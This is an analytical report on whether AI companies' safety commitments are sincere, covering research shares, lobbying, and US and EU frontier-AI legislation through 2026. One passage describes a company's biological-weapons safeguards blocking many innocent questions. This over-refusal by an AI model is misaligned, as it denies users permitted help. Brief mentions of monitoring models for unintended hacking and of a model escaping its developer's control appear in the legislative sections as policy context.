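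Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay could use up nearly half of it. Anthropic also held back the general release of some advanced models, which Amodei said had led to "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It was moving well over 100 people to security and safety work. But smaller-scale research continued, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, so six weeks without pretraining may set Anthropic back by less than that.

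Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the delay, adding about $200 billion to the value of a company worth around $1.3 trillion. The rise may have had nothing to do with the delay, but it makes it hard to argue that investors saw the delay as a serious sacrifice. On the other hand, Anthropic had sold its new shares eleven days earlier, so it can't have announced the delay to get a better price for them.

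Some of Anthropic's earlier decisions look like bigger sacrifices. In the autumn Calvin, the lawyer whom OpenAI had subpoenaed, published a list of Anthropic's failings, and Amodei replied with a list of what it had given up. Anthropic had its Mythos model in February 2026 but delayed its general release until June so that selected partners could use it to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks. Its safeguards against biological weapons block so many innocent questions that competitors use the blocking as a selling point for their own models. It also refused to remove restrictions on the US military's use of its models, which led to a legal battle with the government.

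Thezvi agrees that Anthropic gave up a lot by making these choices but thinks that other considerations left it little choice in several cases. For instance, Anthropic might have been held responsible for a wave of cyberattacks if it had made Mythos generally available. The dispute with the military is the most convincing example, because giving in would have been the easy way to keep a powerful customer. Even in that case, Anthropic may have benefited because some employees and customers admired its refusal.

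Amodei's own theory makes such gains likely. He hopes to start a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's safety practices because those practices attract staff and customers. When recruits join because of a particular practice, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down. If this works, safety improves, but companies also gain commercially from it. The more they gain, the harder it is to tell from their good behaviour whether they would behave well at a loss.

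Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause suggests that companies' voluntary safety commitments have limits. From 2023, its safety policy committed it to stop development if it could no longer keep its models safe. It removed this commitment in February 2026, the same month investors valued the company at $380 billion, up from about $4 billion when it made the promise. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* gives those dates but says they don't prove that money was the reason. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that promising to stop alone no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

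Kaplan's reasoning may well be sound, since a careful company that falls far behind can't do much to make the others careful. But a profit-seeking company would use the same reasoning. Amodei now wants the law to require pauses from everyone, and he wrote in November that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi considered that remark conclusive.

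## How much of the safety conversation companies account for

Critics' claim that companies dominate the conversation about AI safety can be checked by counting, but the result depends on what is counted and who belongs to "industry". The ten most active companies wrote about 3 per cent of the world's recent safety papers, while industry built 96 per cent of the largest AI models in 2021. Some counts of industry cover three frontier AI companies, while others cover every business that has expressed a view on AI.

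### Research papers

The broadest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University that tracks scientific publications. ETO's *AI safety* page covers English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 and credits an organisation with an article if at least one of its researchers is an author. Universities lead, with 646 articles from Carnegie Mellon and 588 from Tsinghua in Beijing. Google has 363 and Microsoft 326. The ten most active companies, which don't include OpenAI or Anthropic, have 1,787 between them. The world total must be about 56,000, since the 11,829 American articles make up 21 per cent of it.

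ETO's definition is very wide, though. *Still a drop in the bucket* explains that ETO trained a model to find anything commonly linked to AI safety or security, and that the model sometimes includes articles that don't belong. One of the ten companies is Robert Bosch, which is better known for car parts. A total this broad is of little use to someone worried about the laws on frontier models. Google's share is also more than three times as high among the most cited tenth of articles, though still only about 2 per cent.

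A narrower count covers ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conferences, which accepted 2,328 papers on AI safety between 2019 and the summer of 2026. Google DeepMind's researchers worked on 107 of them, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51. Together that is at most about 10 per cent, since some papers may have authors from more than one of these companies. The count relies on a language model's reading of titles and abstracts, and it probably misses around a tenth of affiliations. It also leaves out blog posts and company reports, where much safety work appears.

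AI safety research is growing fastest outside the companies and the established safety groups. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) found that the share of papers on safety at ten conferences rose from 0.5 per cent in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025. At the three machine-learning conferences, known safety organisations (including the companies) or their funders were involved in five of the nine safety papers in 2019 and in 150 of 954 in 2026.

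Companies look much more important in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Ilan Strauss and colleagues. The paper compares five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. From January 2020 to March 2025, the companies produced 383 papers on safety and reliability and the universities produced 795, so the companies wrote about a third of the combined total.

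The companies wrote 30 per cent of the generative AI papers but received 60 per cent of the citations, an average of 78 per paper against 22 for the universities. On safety and reliability alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the six universities.

The six American universities don't represent all of academia, which also includes Tsinghua and Oxford, so "a third" describes these eleven institutions and not the field. But the data also has a gap that understates the companies' share. Strauss and colleagues noticed that it was missing an OpenAI paper with 13,000 citations, which would have added more than a tenth to the companies' total.

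How a study counts shared papers also affects the result. If one of a paper's four authors works at OpenAI, ETO would credit OpenAI with a whole paper, while Strauss and colleagues would credit it with a quarter of one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts an asterisk beside references that an AI company published or that have mostly company authors. By that rule, this paper would probably count as independent.

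Citations measure influence better than the number of papers does, but they only capture influence over other researchers. Someone who cites a company's paper for its method may reject the company's views on regulation. Some citations may also come from colleagues. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that industry-funded AI papers are more insular than others.

Companies could still influence which safety problems people work on. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) classified 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It put 39 per cent under better ways of training models on human feedback and 24 per cent under interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It found no papers on the risks of several AI systems interacting, or on controlling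 a model that doesn't share its developer's aims. Human feedback makes chatbots more useful as well as safer, so a company would have reason to study it even if safety weren't a concern.

Universities, however, neglect some of the same problems. Strauss and colleagues searched for work on high-stakes uses and harms such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, and found it in only 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers. But they also found that research on ethics and bias now comes almost entirely from academics.

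Silva found that only 8 of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and connected this to the safety frameworks of frontier developers, most of which have no trigger for discriminatory harm (Nvidia's and Cohere's do). But Silva also holds government institutes and nonprofits responsible for deciding what counts as safety. If all three groups use the same definition, we can't tell from a count of papers which of them chose it.

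People outside industry write most of the research on how companies try to develop AI responsibly. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviewed 161 papers on the subject, published from 2019 to August 2025. Academics contributed to 87 per cent of them and industry researchers to about 20 per cent.

None of these counts includes what companies do not publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, an online analysis of publications by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, found that safety made up a falling share of Anthropic's output. Readers replied that it had missed Anthropic's separate alignment research website, and that frontier companies publish very little of their work on making language models more capable. Publications are therefore a poor guide to how much effort a company puts into safety.

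### Computing power, staff and money

Companies' lead in resources is older and much larger. MIT Sloan summarises research by Neil Thompson and Nur Ahmed, who found that industry built 96 per cent of the largest AI models, and that its models were on average 29 times as large as those from universities. About 70 per cent of people with a doctorate in AI went into industry, up from 20 per cent two decades earlier. Universities can write papers about AI without being able to train a large model, and only 38 per cent of papers at leading AI conferences had an industry co-author in 2020, up from 22 per cent in 2000.

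These figures are several years old, and they measure the size of models, not how much computing power goes to safety. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) also attributes almost all of the most expensive training runs to industry.

Access to information is even more unequal. Only the developer has the logs of how people use a closed model, the internal reports of what went wrong, and the training data. Outsiders can download and test an open-weight model, but this doesn't tell them how millions of people use ChatGPT. Academics have more freedom than a product's seller to study its harms, but they can't see much of what happens to its users, which may partly explain the universities' 6 per cent.

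Estimates of how many safety staff the companies employ differ widely. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimated that 620 people worked full-time on technical AI safety. It counted 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, together about 15 per cent of the field. Six months later, Bloomberg published Parmy Olson's column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026). According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, including about 200 at OpenAI.

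The counts of 15 and 200 safety researchers at OpenAI must use different definitions, because new hires alone can't explain the gap. The forum post's estimates came from organisations' websites, and Mentat complains that Olson's figure comes without a definition of safety work. Replacing the post's company figures with Olson's 373, while keeping its count of 530 researchers outside the companies, raises the companies' share from 15 to about 40 per cent. But a researcher commenting on the post said that it also missed many academics who work on safety without using the label, and counting them would lower the share.

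Olson's 373 people were 3.4 per cent of the more than 11,000 who worked at the four companies, but they outnumbered the staff listed in the forum post for three public bodies meant to check the companies' work. The post listed 50 technical and 25 governance staff at Britain's AI Security Institute, 50 people at the European AI Office, and 10 at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The financial comparison is rougher still, since companies don't publish safety budgets. The nonprofit FAR.AI announced more than $30 million in commitments for 2025 from Coefficient Giving and other funders (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026)). That is a lot for a safety charity, but only about 3 per cent of the cost of a billion-dollar training run. If Olson's 373 people each earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, a forum participant's estimate for researchers at large AI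 companies, their pay alone came to roughly $300 million or more.

Coefficient Giving gave around $1 billion in total in 2025, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, but this total covers all of its causes, and some of its AI grants aren't public. The bulletin's November 2026 edition warns that many of its figures are guesses and that some money may be counted twice, when one funder gives through another.

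### Access to officials

Industry seems to have far more contact with officials than other groups do. It hired 85 per cent of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI issues in 2023. In Brussels, it took part in 77 per cent of the meetings on AI that top European Commission officials entered in the public register.

Neither figure is about frontier AI companies alone. A bank that sends a lobbyist to discuss automated lending counts towards the 85 per cent, although it may have no view on existential risk. A lobbyist who mentions AI once counts the same as one who works on nothing else. The Brussels figure covers only registered meetings with top officials, so it misses phone calls, conferences and conversations with the junior staff who often write first drafts. Both figures are also old by the standards of AI policy.

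In *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) recommend involving a broader range of groups in AI policy to avoid capture. That would reduce industry's share of meetings almost by definition, but its effect on policy would depend on how seriously officials took the new groups.

### Written comments to US agencies

When a US federal agency plans a rule or wants advice, it usually opens a docket, a public file to which anyone can submit comments. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied 40 dockets on AI at ten agencies. They chose dockets that had led to some government response, such as a report or guidance, and used freedom-of-information requests to get comments that agencies hadn't published.

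The dockets attracted 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped those shorter than two pages, along with copies from mass campaigns and files without readable text, which left 2,664. Businesses wrote 709 of these, or 27 per cent. They were the largest group, but far less dominant than among lobbyists. The length rule removed 8,327 comments from individuals. If the count had included them, members of the public would have written most of the comments.

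Tran and colleagues studied which groups give regulators evidence. They used language models to find the sources each comment cited and sort them into research articles, laws, government documents and websites. They compared the groups statistically, allowing for comment length and for organisations that commented repeatedly.

| Type of commenter | Sources cited, relative to a business comment of the same length |
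|---|---|
| University | 2.4 times |
| Civil society organisation | 2.3 times |
| Government body | 2.2 times |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 times |
| Individual | 0.6 times |

Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited laws about three times as often as businesses did, so companies may be leaving legal arguments to the associations that represent them.

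There was no reliable difference between businesses and others in how much they cited their own work. The researchers had expected businesses to do so more, as food companies do in public health consultations. Just 38 organisations, including companies, civil society groups and universities, accounted for 55 per cent of all self-citations.

In the paper's figures, about 16 per cent of the research that businesses cited was their own, compared with 40 per cent for universities. The paper's discussion contradicts this by describing businesses as the group that most often refers to its own research. When businesses did cite their own research, they stood out for how often they cited preprints, which hadn't yet gone through peer review. Preprints made up 64 per cent of these citations, though that figure is based on only 117 citations.

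Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments *alone*. That seems right, but counting citations misses the evidence companies are best placed to give. An AI company can describe how its unreleased model behaved in a test without citing anybody, and an official may find this more useful than twenty journal articles. The business group also includes every sort of business, so frontier companies might behave differently from other businesses in it. Many of the dockets haven't produced a rule, so the study couldn't test whether any comment made a difference.

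### The news

Good counts of whom journalists quote on AI risk are scarce. Tran and colleagues write that industry has "an enormous advantage" in influencing policy through the media, and cite Birhane and colleagues' study of 100 news articles. But Birhane and colleagues looked for signs of capture and did not count speakers, and most of their articles came from a search that favoured headlines about companies.

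A proper count would start with a random sample of stories about AI risk and record the employer of everyone quoted. People like Jacob Coxon and Geoffrey Hinton, who warned about AI risk after leaving AI companies, would be hard to classify. The same coverage would look dominated by companies or hostile to them, depending on whether former employees were counted as industry voices or as critics. It would also help to separate stories where an executive explains AI risk to the public from those where a spokesperson responds to an accident.

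### Why the shares differ

| What is counted | Who counts as industry | Industry's share | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety articles worldwide, broadly defined | Ten most active companies | 3% | 2019–2024 |
| Safety papers at three leading conferences | Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic | About 10% at most | 2019–2026 |
| Safety and reliability papers from 11 institutions | Five AI companies | 33% | 2020–2025 |
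| Citations of generative AI papers from the same 11 | Five AI companies | 60% | 2020–2025 |
| Technical safety staff | Four AI companies (Meta in the lower estimate, xAI in the higher) | 15% to 40% | 2025–2026 |
| Largest AI models | All companies | 96% | 2021 |
| Washington lobbyists on AI | All industry | 85% | 2023 |
| Top European Commission officials' AI meetings | All industry | 77% | Early 2020s |
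| Longer comments to US agencies on AI | All businesses, without trade associations | 27% | Up to 2026 |
| People quoted in the news on AI risk | Any definition | No good count | – |

Companies' share of the safety conversation is largest where taking part is expensive. A doctoral student can write a safety paper, and anyone can comment on a docket in an afternoon, but training a frontier model is extremely expensive. Meetings with officials fall somewhere in between, because officials have limited time and companies can pay people to seek meetings all year.

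Companies also choose where to take part. A professor needs publications to get promoted, whereas a company may prefer to keep a useful result from its competitors. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind published far less in 2024 than in 2023, and cite reports that it was holding research back for competitive reasons. Withholding research would lower the company's share of papers while increasing what only it knows. Similarly, a firm that can get a private meeting has less need to write a long public comment.

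A large share of the conversation would give companies control only if they wanted the same thing and officials listened to them. Companies disagree on many AI bills. If 85 of 100 lobbyists came from industry, and 45 of those supported a safety bill while 40 opposed it, the two industry sides would nearly cancel out and the other 15 lobbyists could decide the outcome.

How much attention each contribution gets matters as well. If *s* is the companies' share of contributions and each one gets *w* times as much attention as somebody else's, then their share of attention is

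*sw* / (*sw* + 1 − *s*).

In the data from Strauss and colleagues, companies wrote 30 per cent of the papers but received 60 per cent of the citations, because their papers averaged about 3.5 times as many citations as the others (78 against 22). Businesses submitted 27 per cent of the comments to agencies, but nobody knows how much weight officials give those comments relative to others. If officials gave a business comment three times the weight of any other, businesses would get 53 per cent of the attention. If they gave it a third of the weight, businesses would get 11 per cent.

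There are reasons to think *w* is often above 1. An expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) complained that people assume "the AI labs have the best scientists, so they know what they're talking about". Tran and colleagues also review research on American rulemaking, which finds that businesses have had disproportionate influence on final rules.

But a group can get attention without getting its way. Tran and colleagues also describe a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, it made no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them. Love explains this as a way to protect a rule against legal challenges. Counting those citations would therefore have overstated the groups' influence.

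## What AI companies have asked of lawmakers and what they got

A company's requests to legislators are better evidence of its aims than its executives' essays or its critics' guesses, and the rival explanations predict different requests. A company that wants a barrier to entry would support licences, audits and similar duties that apply to small firms, or at least to any firm about to catch up. A company that wants weak rules would oppose binding laws, ask Congress to override state laws while putting little in their place, and offer voluntary pledges. A sincerely worried company would support rules that slow it down or cost it money, including some that cost it more than they cost its rivals.

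These predictions overlap. A worried company may oppose a bill it thinks is badly written, and a company that wants weak rules may endorse a mild law to head off a strict one. Private requests are more revealing than public ones because a company doesn't make them to impress the public. The changes a company wants once a bill exists are also more revealing.

Five laws and bills provide much of the evidence. Three of the thresholds below are based on the number of calculations used to train a model, called training operations, which is a rough measure of the model's size.

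| Law or bill | Whom it covers | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | All developers of such models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Documentation for all; risk testing, incident reports and security above the threshold | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | Models that took over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Safety plan, ability to shut down, yearly outside audit, reasonable care to prevent catastrophe | Vetoed in September 2024 |
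| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with the fullest duties above $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
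| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar to California's, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The New York terms appear in The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois audit as the first in any state law.

### The EU AI Act

In May 2023, the month Altman asked the Senate for licensing rules, he also said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the EU's planned AI Act. He took this back within days. *TIME* magazine then obtained documents showing that OpenAI had privately lobbied European officials in 2022, arguing that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a "high-risk" system. That label would have brought strict requirements for testing, record-keeping and human oversight.

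OpenAI got much of what it wanted. The final Act puts general-purpose models in their own category, with lighter duties than high-risk systems. A company hoping to burden its rivals would have had little reason to fight the high-risk label, which would have hurt a start-up more than OpenAI. But OpenAI may also have believed that the label should apply to particular uses, such as sorting job applications, rather than to the underlying model.

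Mistral, a French open-weight developer competing with the incumbents, also wanted lighter rules. One of its advisers had been France's digital minister. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The European Parliament refused, and the binding duties stayed, though open-weight developers whose models fall below the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute are exempt from some documentation requirements.

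In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the EU's code of practice, which describes how to comply with the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the code went further than the Act.

### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

SB 1047 was a good test of whether leading companies wanted a barrier to entry, because it had no exemption based on revenue and would have covered a start-up that raised enough money to train a $100 million model. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI's chief executive had asked for licences in May 2023, and SB 1047 didn't go as far as requiring them. But OpenAI wrote in August 2024 that Congress should deal with the matter and that the bill might drive companies out of California. Elon Musk, who was building xAI, supported the bill.

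Anthropic said in July 2024 that it would support SB 1047 if the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, amended it. The company wanted him to remove a proposed state agency for frontier models and to bar the attorney general from suing over poor safety practices before they caused harm. Wiener removed the agency and limited lawsuits before harm mainly to cases of imminent threat. Anthropic then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but never formally endorsed it.

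Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it singled out large models regardless of how people used them. The companies' opposition may have swayed him, but so may opposition from Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, required much less, with no shutdown duty and no general duty of care. An early version required outside audits, but legislators removed that requirement shortly before Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025. Technology companies had fought similar audits elsewhere, though the timing alone doesn't prove that they got this requirement removed.

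When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it pointed out that leading developers already did most of what the bill required. Supporting the bill therefore committed Anthropic to little extra work. OpenAI didn't endorse the bill, but asked Newsom to treat a company as complying with state rules if it had signed the EU's code or a testing agreement with the federal government. This would have saved OpenAI some duplicate work and left California with less say.

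### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train their models, banned them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Technology companies and investors lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul for changes. She signed it that December on condition that the legislature rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewrite removed the ban, cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million, and replaced the spending threshold with one of $500 million in revenue.

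These changes weakened the law and removed most of its potential as a barrier to entry. A company that wanted protection from start-ups would have defended the original threshold.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic helped pass SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. This account omits that his co-founder Jack Clark complained in June 2025 that the RAISE Act, New York's bill, was too broad and that its fines could endanger smaller companies. Both OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the version that Hochul signed.

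Illinois is better evidence that Anthropic will accept stricter rules. SB 315 brought back the yearly outside audit that California had dropped. A company of Anthropic's size can easily afford the fixed cost of an audit, but the auditors might find something embarrassing.

### Preemption

A request for federal preemption is hard to interpret without knowing what would replace the state laws. A strict federal law that overrode weaker state laws would increase regulation, while a federal law that imposed few duties on companies would reduce it.

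In early 2025 the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan. Dinesh's *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a Georgetown University student paper, compared seven companies' comments with the plan released five months later. OpenAI asked the government to preempt state rules on frontier model security, citing SB 1047 as an example, and said its ideal was a "voluntary partnership" between government and industry. Google and Amazon also asked for preemption. The plan threatened to reduce federal funding for states with burdensome AI laws.

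Dinesh argues that the similarities can't be a coincidence, partly because agencies must consider the comments they receive. But that duty applies to formal regulations, and the plan wasn't one. The administration also already disliked regulation. The more specific matches are more convincing. Meta had asked for a nationwide permit for data centres and a faster process under one section of the Clean Water Act, and the plan took up both ideas. But Google, OpenAI and Meta had all wanted looser controls on exports of AI technology, and the plan tightened enforcement instead.

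In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, without creating any federal rules. Amodei opposed this publicly. The Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1.

President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered onerous. The order also threatened some states' broadband funding. It could not repeal a state law by itself, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later. The White House (2026) proposed a national framework, but Congress still had to act on it.

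By mid-2026 the federal government was moving slightly towards oversight. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The same month, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework with evaluations, third-party audits and safety conditions for government purchases. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that these requirements depend on groundwork that the blueprint leaves out. Still, they went well beyond the voluntary partnership that OpenAI had wanted a year earlier. OpenAI still wanted regulation only at the federal level, while Anthropic supported state laws too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026).

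### Money for lobbyists and elections

OpenAI and Anthropic, the most vocal companies in the safety debate, spent relatively little on lobbying. From 2020 to August 2025, OpenAI spent $2.6 million on federal lobbying and Anthropic $1.4 million, together about 1.3 per cent of the total for the eight companies in Dinesh's paper. Over the same period, Meta spent $90.9 million, Amazon $84.5 million, Google $58.2 million and Microsoft $44.2 million.

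The larger companies spent much of their lobbying money on issues other than AI. Dinesh counted only the 2024 bills with words such as "artificial intelligence" or "algorithms" in their titles, and found that Microsoft had lobbied on 30, Google on 22, Meta on 11, OpenAI on 9 and Anthropic on 4. This method misses AI clauses in bills on other subjects. The House, for example, put its ten-year ban on state enforcement in a budget bill.

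In the 2026 elections, two AI-funded networks of super PACs supported opposing policies.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | One light federal framework | Stricter safeguards |
| Main donors from AI | Greg Brockman, Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz | Anthropic |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Backed candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

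The spending and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published while two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. Anthropic had given Public First Action $40 million by September, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*. That was half of what the group had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). But Anthropic had barred the group from spending its first $20 million on federal elections.

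Leading the Future's higher success rate isn't very informative, because the network backed many candidates in safe seats. The networks opposed each other directly over Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Public First spent $15 million to help him, nearly a quarter of its total, and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Bores lost the primary in June, but Scott Wiener won a seat in Congress with Public First's help.

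Campaign spending didn't reliably win agreement, either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. NDTV Profit points out that access can still help a group block a bill, which is much easier than passing one.

Brockman is OpenAI's president, but both companies say they are independent of the political groups. After the Bores race, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that he and his wife gave $50 million in all to campaigns, mostly Republican ones.

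Meta planned to spend at state level, with $20 million for a committee in California and $45 million for another called the American Technology Excellence Project, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

Anthropic's donations count against the idea that it wants no regulation, since it could simply have stayed out of the elections. They are less useful for judging whether its support for regulation is sincere or a way to protect itself from competition, because either motive could lead a company to support candidates who favour strict rules.

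### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, along with Brockman for OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord on frontier AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and set up a board committee to read the results and make sure problems get fixed.

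The accord has no penalties, and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) adds that it leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will use. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that companies had already adopted or promised some of its measures.

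The accord was weaker than what Anthropic and OpenAI had spent the month calling for, which fits the prediction that companies want weak rules. But the companies couldn't opt for a law that the president wouldn't support, and Trump had promised that same day never to stifle the technology's growth. Amodei told reporters at the White House that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

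The newsletter article *Incumbent Advantage* interprets the accord as an attempt to build a barrier to entry. It points to a sentence about possibly making the four steps law later. If Congress did this, the six companies would already comply, while smaller developers would have to pay for new auditors and committees. This interpretation is possible, but Meta and Nvidia have both released open-weight models, so at least two signatories would have had reason to object to a plan to shut such models out. The accord itself also imposes no cost on anyone who didn't sign.

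### The bill Anthropic wrote in private

Amodei's June essay compared frontier models to aeroplanes. He wanted qualified third parties to test every model above a certain size, and the government to be able to block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Anthropic then turned its proposals into a draft bill and gave it privately to a few congressional offices. On 16 October Politico published a leaked copy.

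| | Public position before the leak | Private draft | Amodei's November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a model | Government can act on unacceptable risks found by outside tests | Commerce Department must ask a federal court, and only for a foreseeable and imminent catastrophe | Regulators can block release, training or internal use |
| Evaluators | A public agency, or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects | Outside firms register with the Commerce Department but need no licence | Public agencies or licensed third parties |
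| State laws | Override them only with a very strong federal standard | Override some on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports | States can go further in most areas |

The draft counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) observes that none of the incidents companies had disclosed was that serious. A court could still act on a threat before any damage occurred, but the Commerce Department would have to prove a danger bigger than anything AI had yet caused.

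Safety advocates objected that Anthropic's leaked draft bill was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in July. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the advocates thought unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the easiest checks at the lowest price. The draft allowed a developer to pay its evaluator as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

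Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted. He said the thresholds came from California law, and that some members of Congress would support a bill only if it limited regulation by states or the federal government. He promised to rewrite the part on preemption so that states would keep a role in areas such as standards for evaluators.

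*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this defence and rejects most of it. Mowshowitz accepts that a draft meant for Congress needn't be a company's ideal law, but he thinks it was a very bad sign that Anthropic would offer these terms as a starting point. A negotiator who wants strong rules usually begins by asking for more than they expect to get.

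The draft is probably the best evidence that Anthropic wants weaker rules than its essays suggest. It resembles Anthropic's 2024 request that Wiener limit the state's power to act before harm occurred. Anthropic may have had another motive for the narrow blocking power. The draft would stop every agency except the Commerce Department from suspending a model, and Mowshowitz mentions that the government had already taken ad hoc action against Anthropic's Fable 5. A company in conflict with the administration has an obvious reason to want a judge involved, as does anyone worried that officials might abuse the power.

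The draft would be a weak barrier to entry. According to Baker Botts, the framework behind it covers only developers of very large models that have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on research. The spending test would cover a well-funded challenger with few sales, but most start-ups would never spend close to that much.

### The November proposals

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a plan for limiting frontier AI. In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and rules to pace the frontier more generally.

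The law would apply only to frontier companies, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model when they began to train it or use it internally. Regulators could block training as well as release. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. An agency would also set capability thresholds that no developer could pass without matching improvements in safety.

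The waiting period could slow down the leading company more than its rivals. If a developer produces a much more capable model every six months and would otherwise use each one immediately to help build the next, a wait of 60 to 90 days would take away that help for a third to half of each cycle. A rival that made smaller advances wouldn't have to wait at all. We would expect such a rule from sincere concern, since a market leader trying to protect its lead would choose the opposite.

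Amodei also addressed product liability, which Townhall had criticised him for leaving out in September. In passages quoted by thezvi, he writes that regulation shouldn't weaken existing liability and that obeying the new law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. A company that wanted safety rules to protect it from lawsuits would not have volunteered this.

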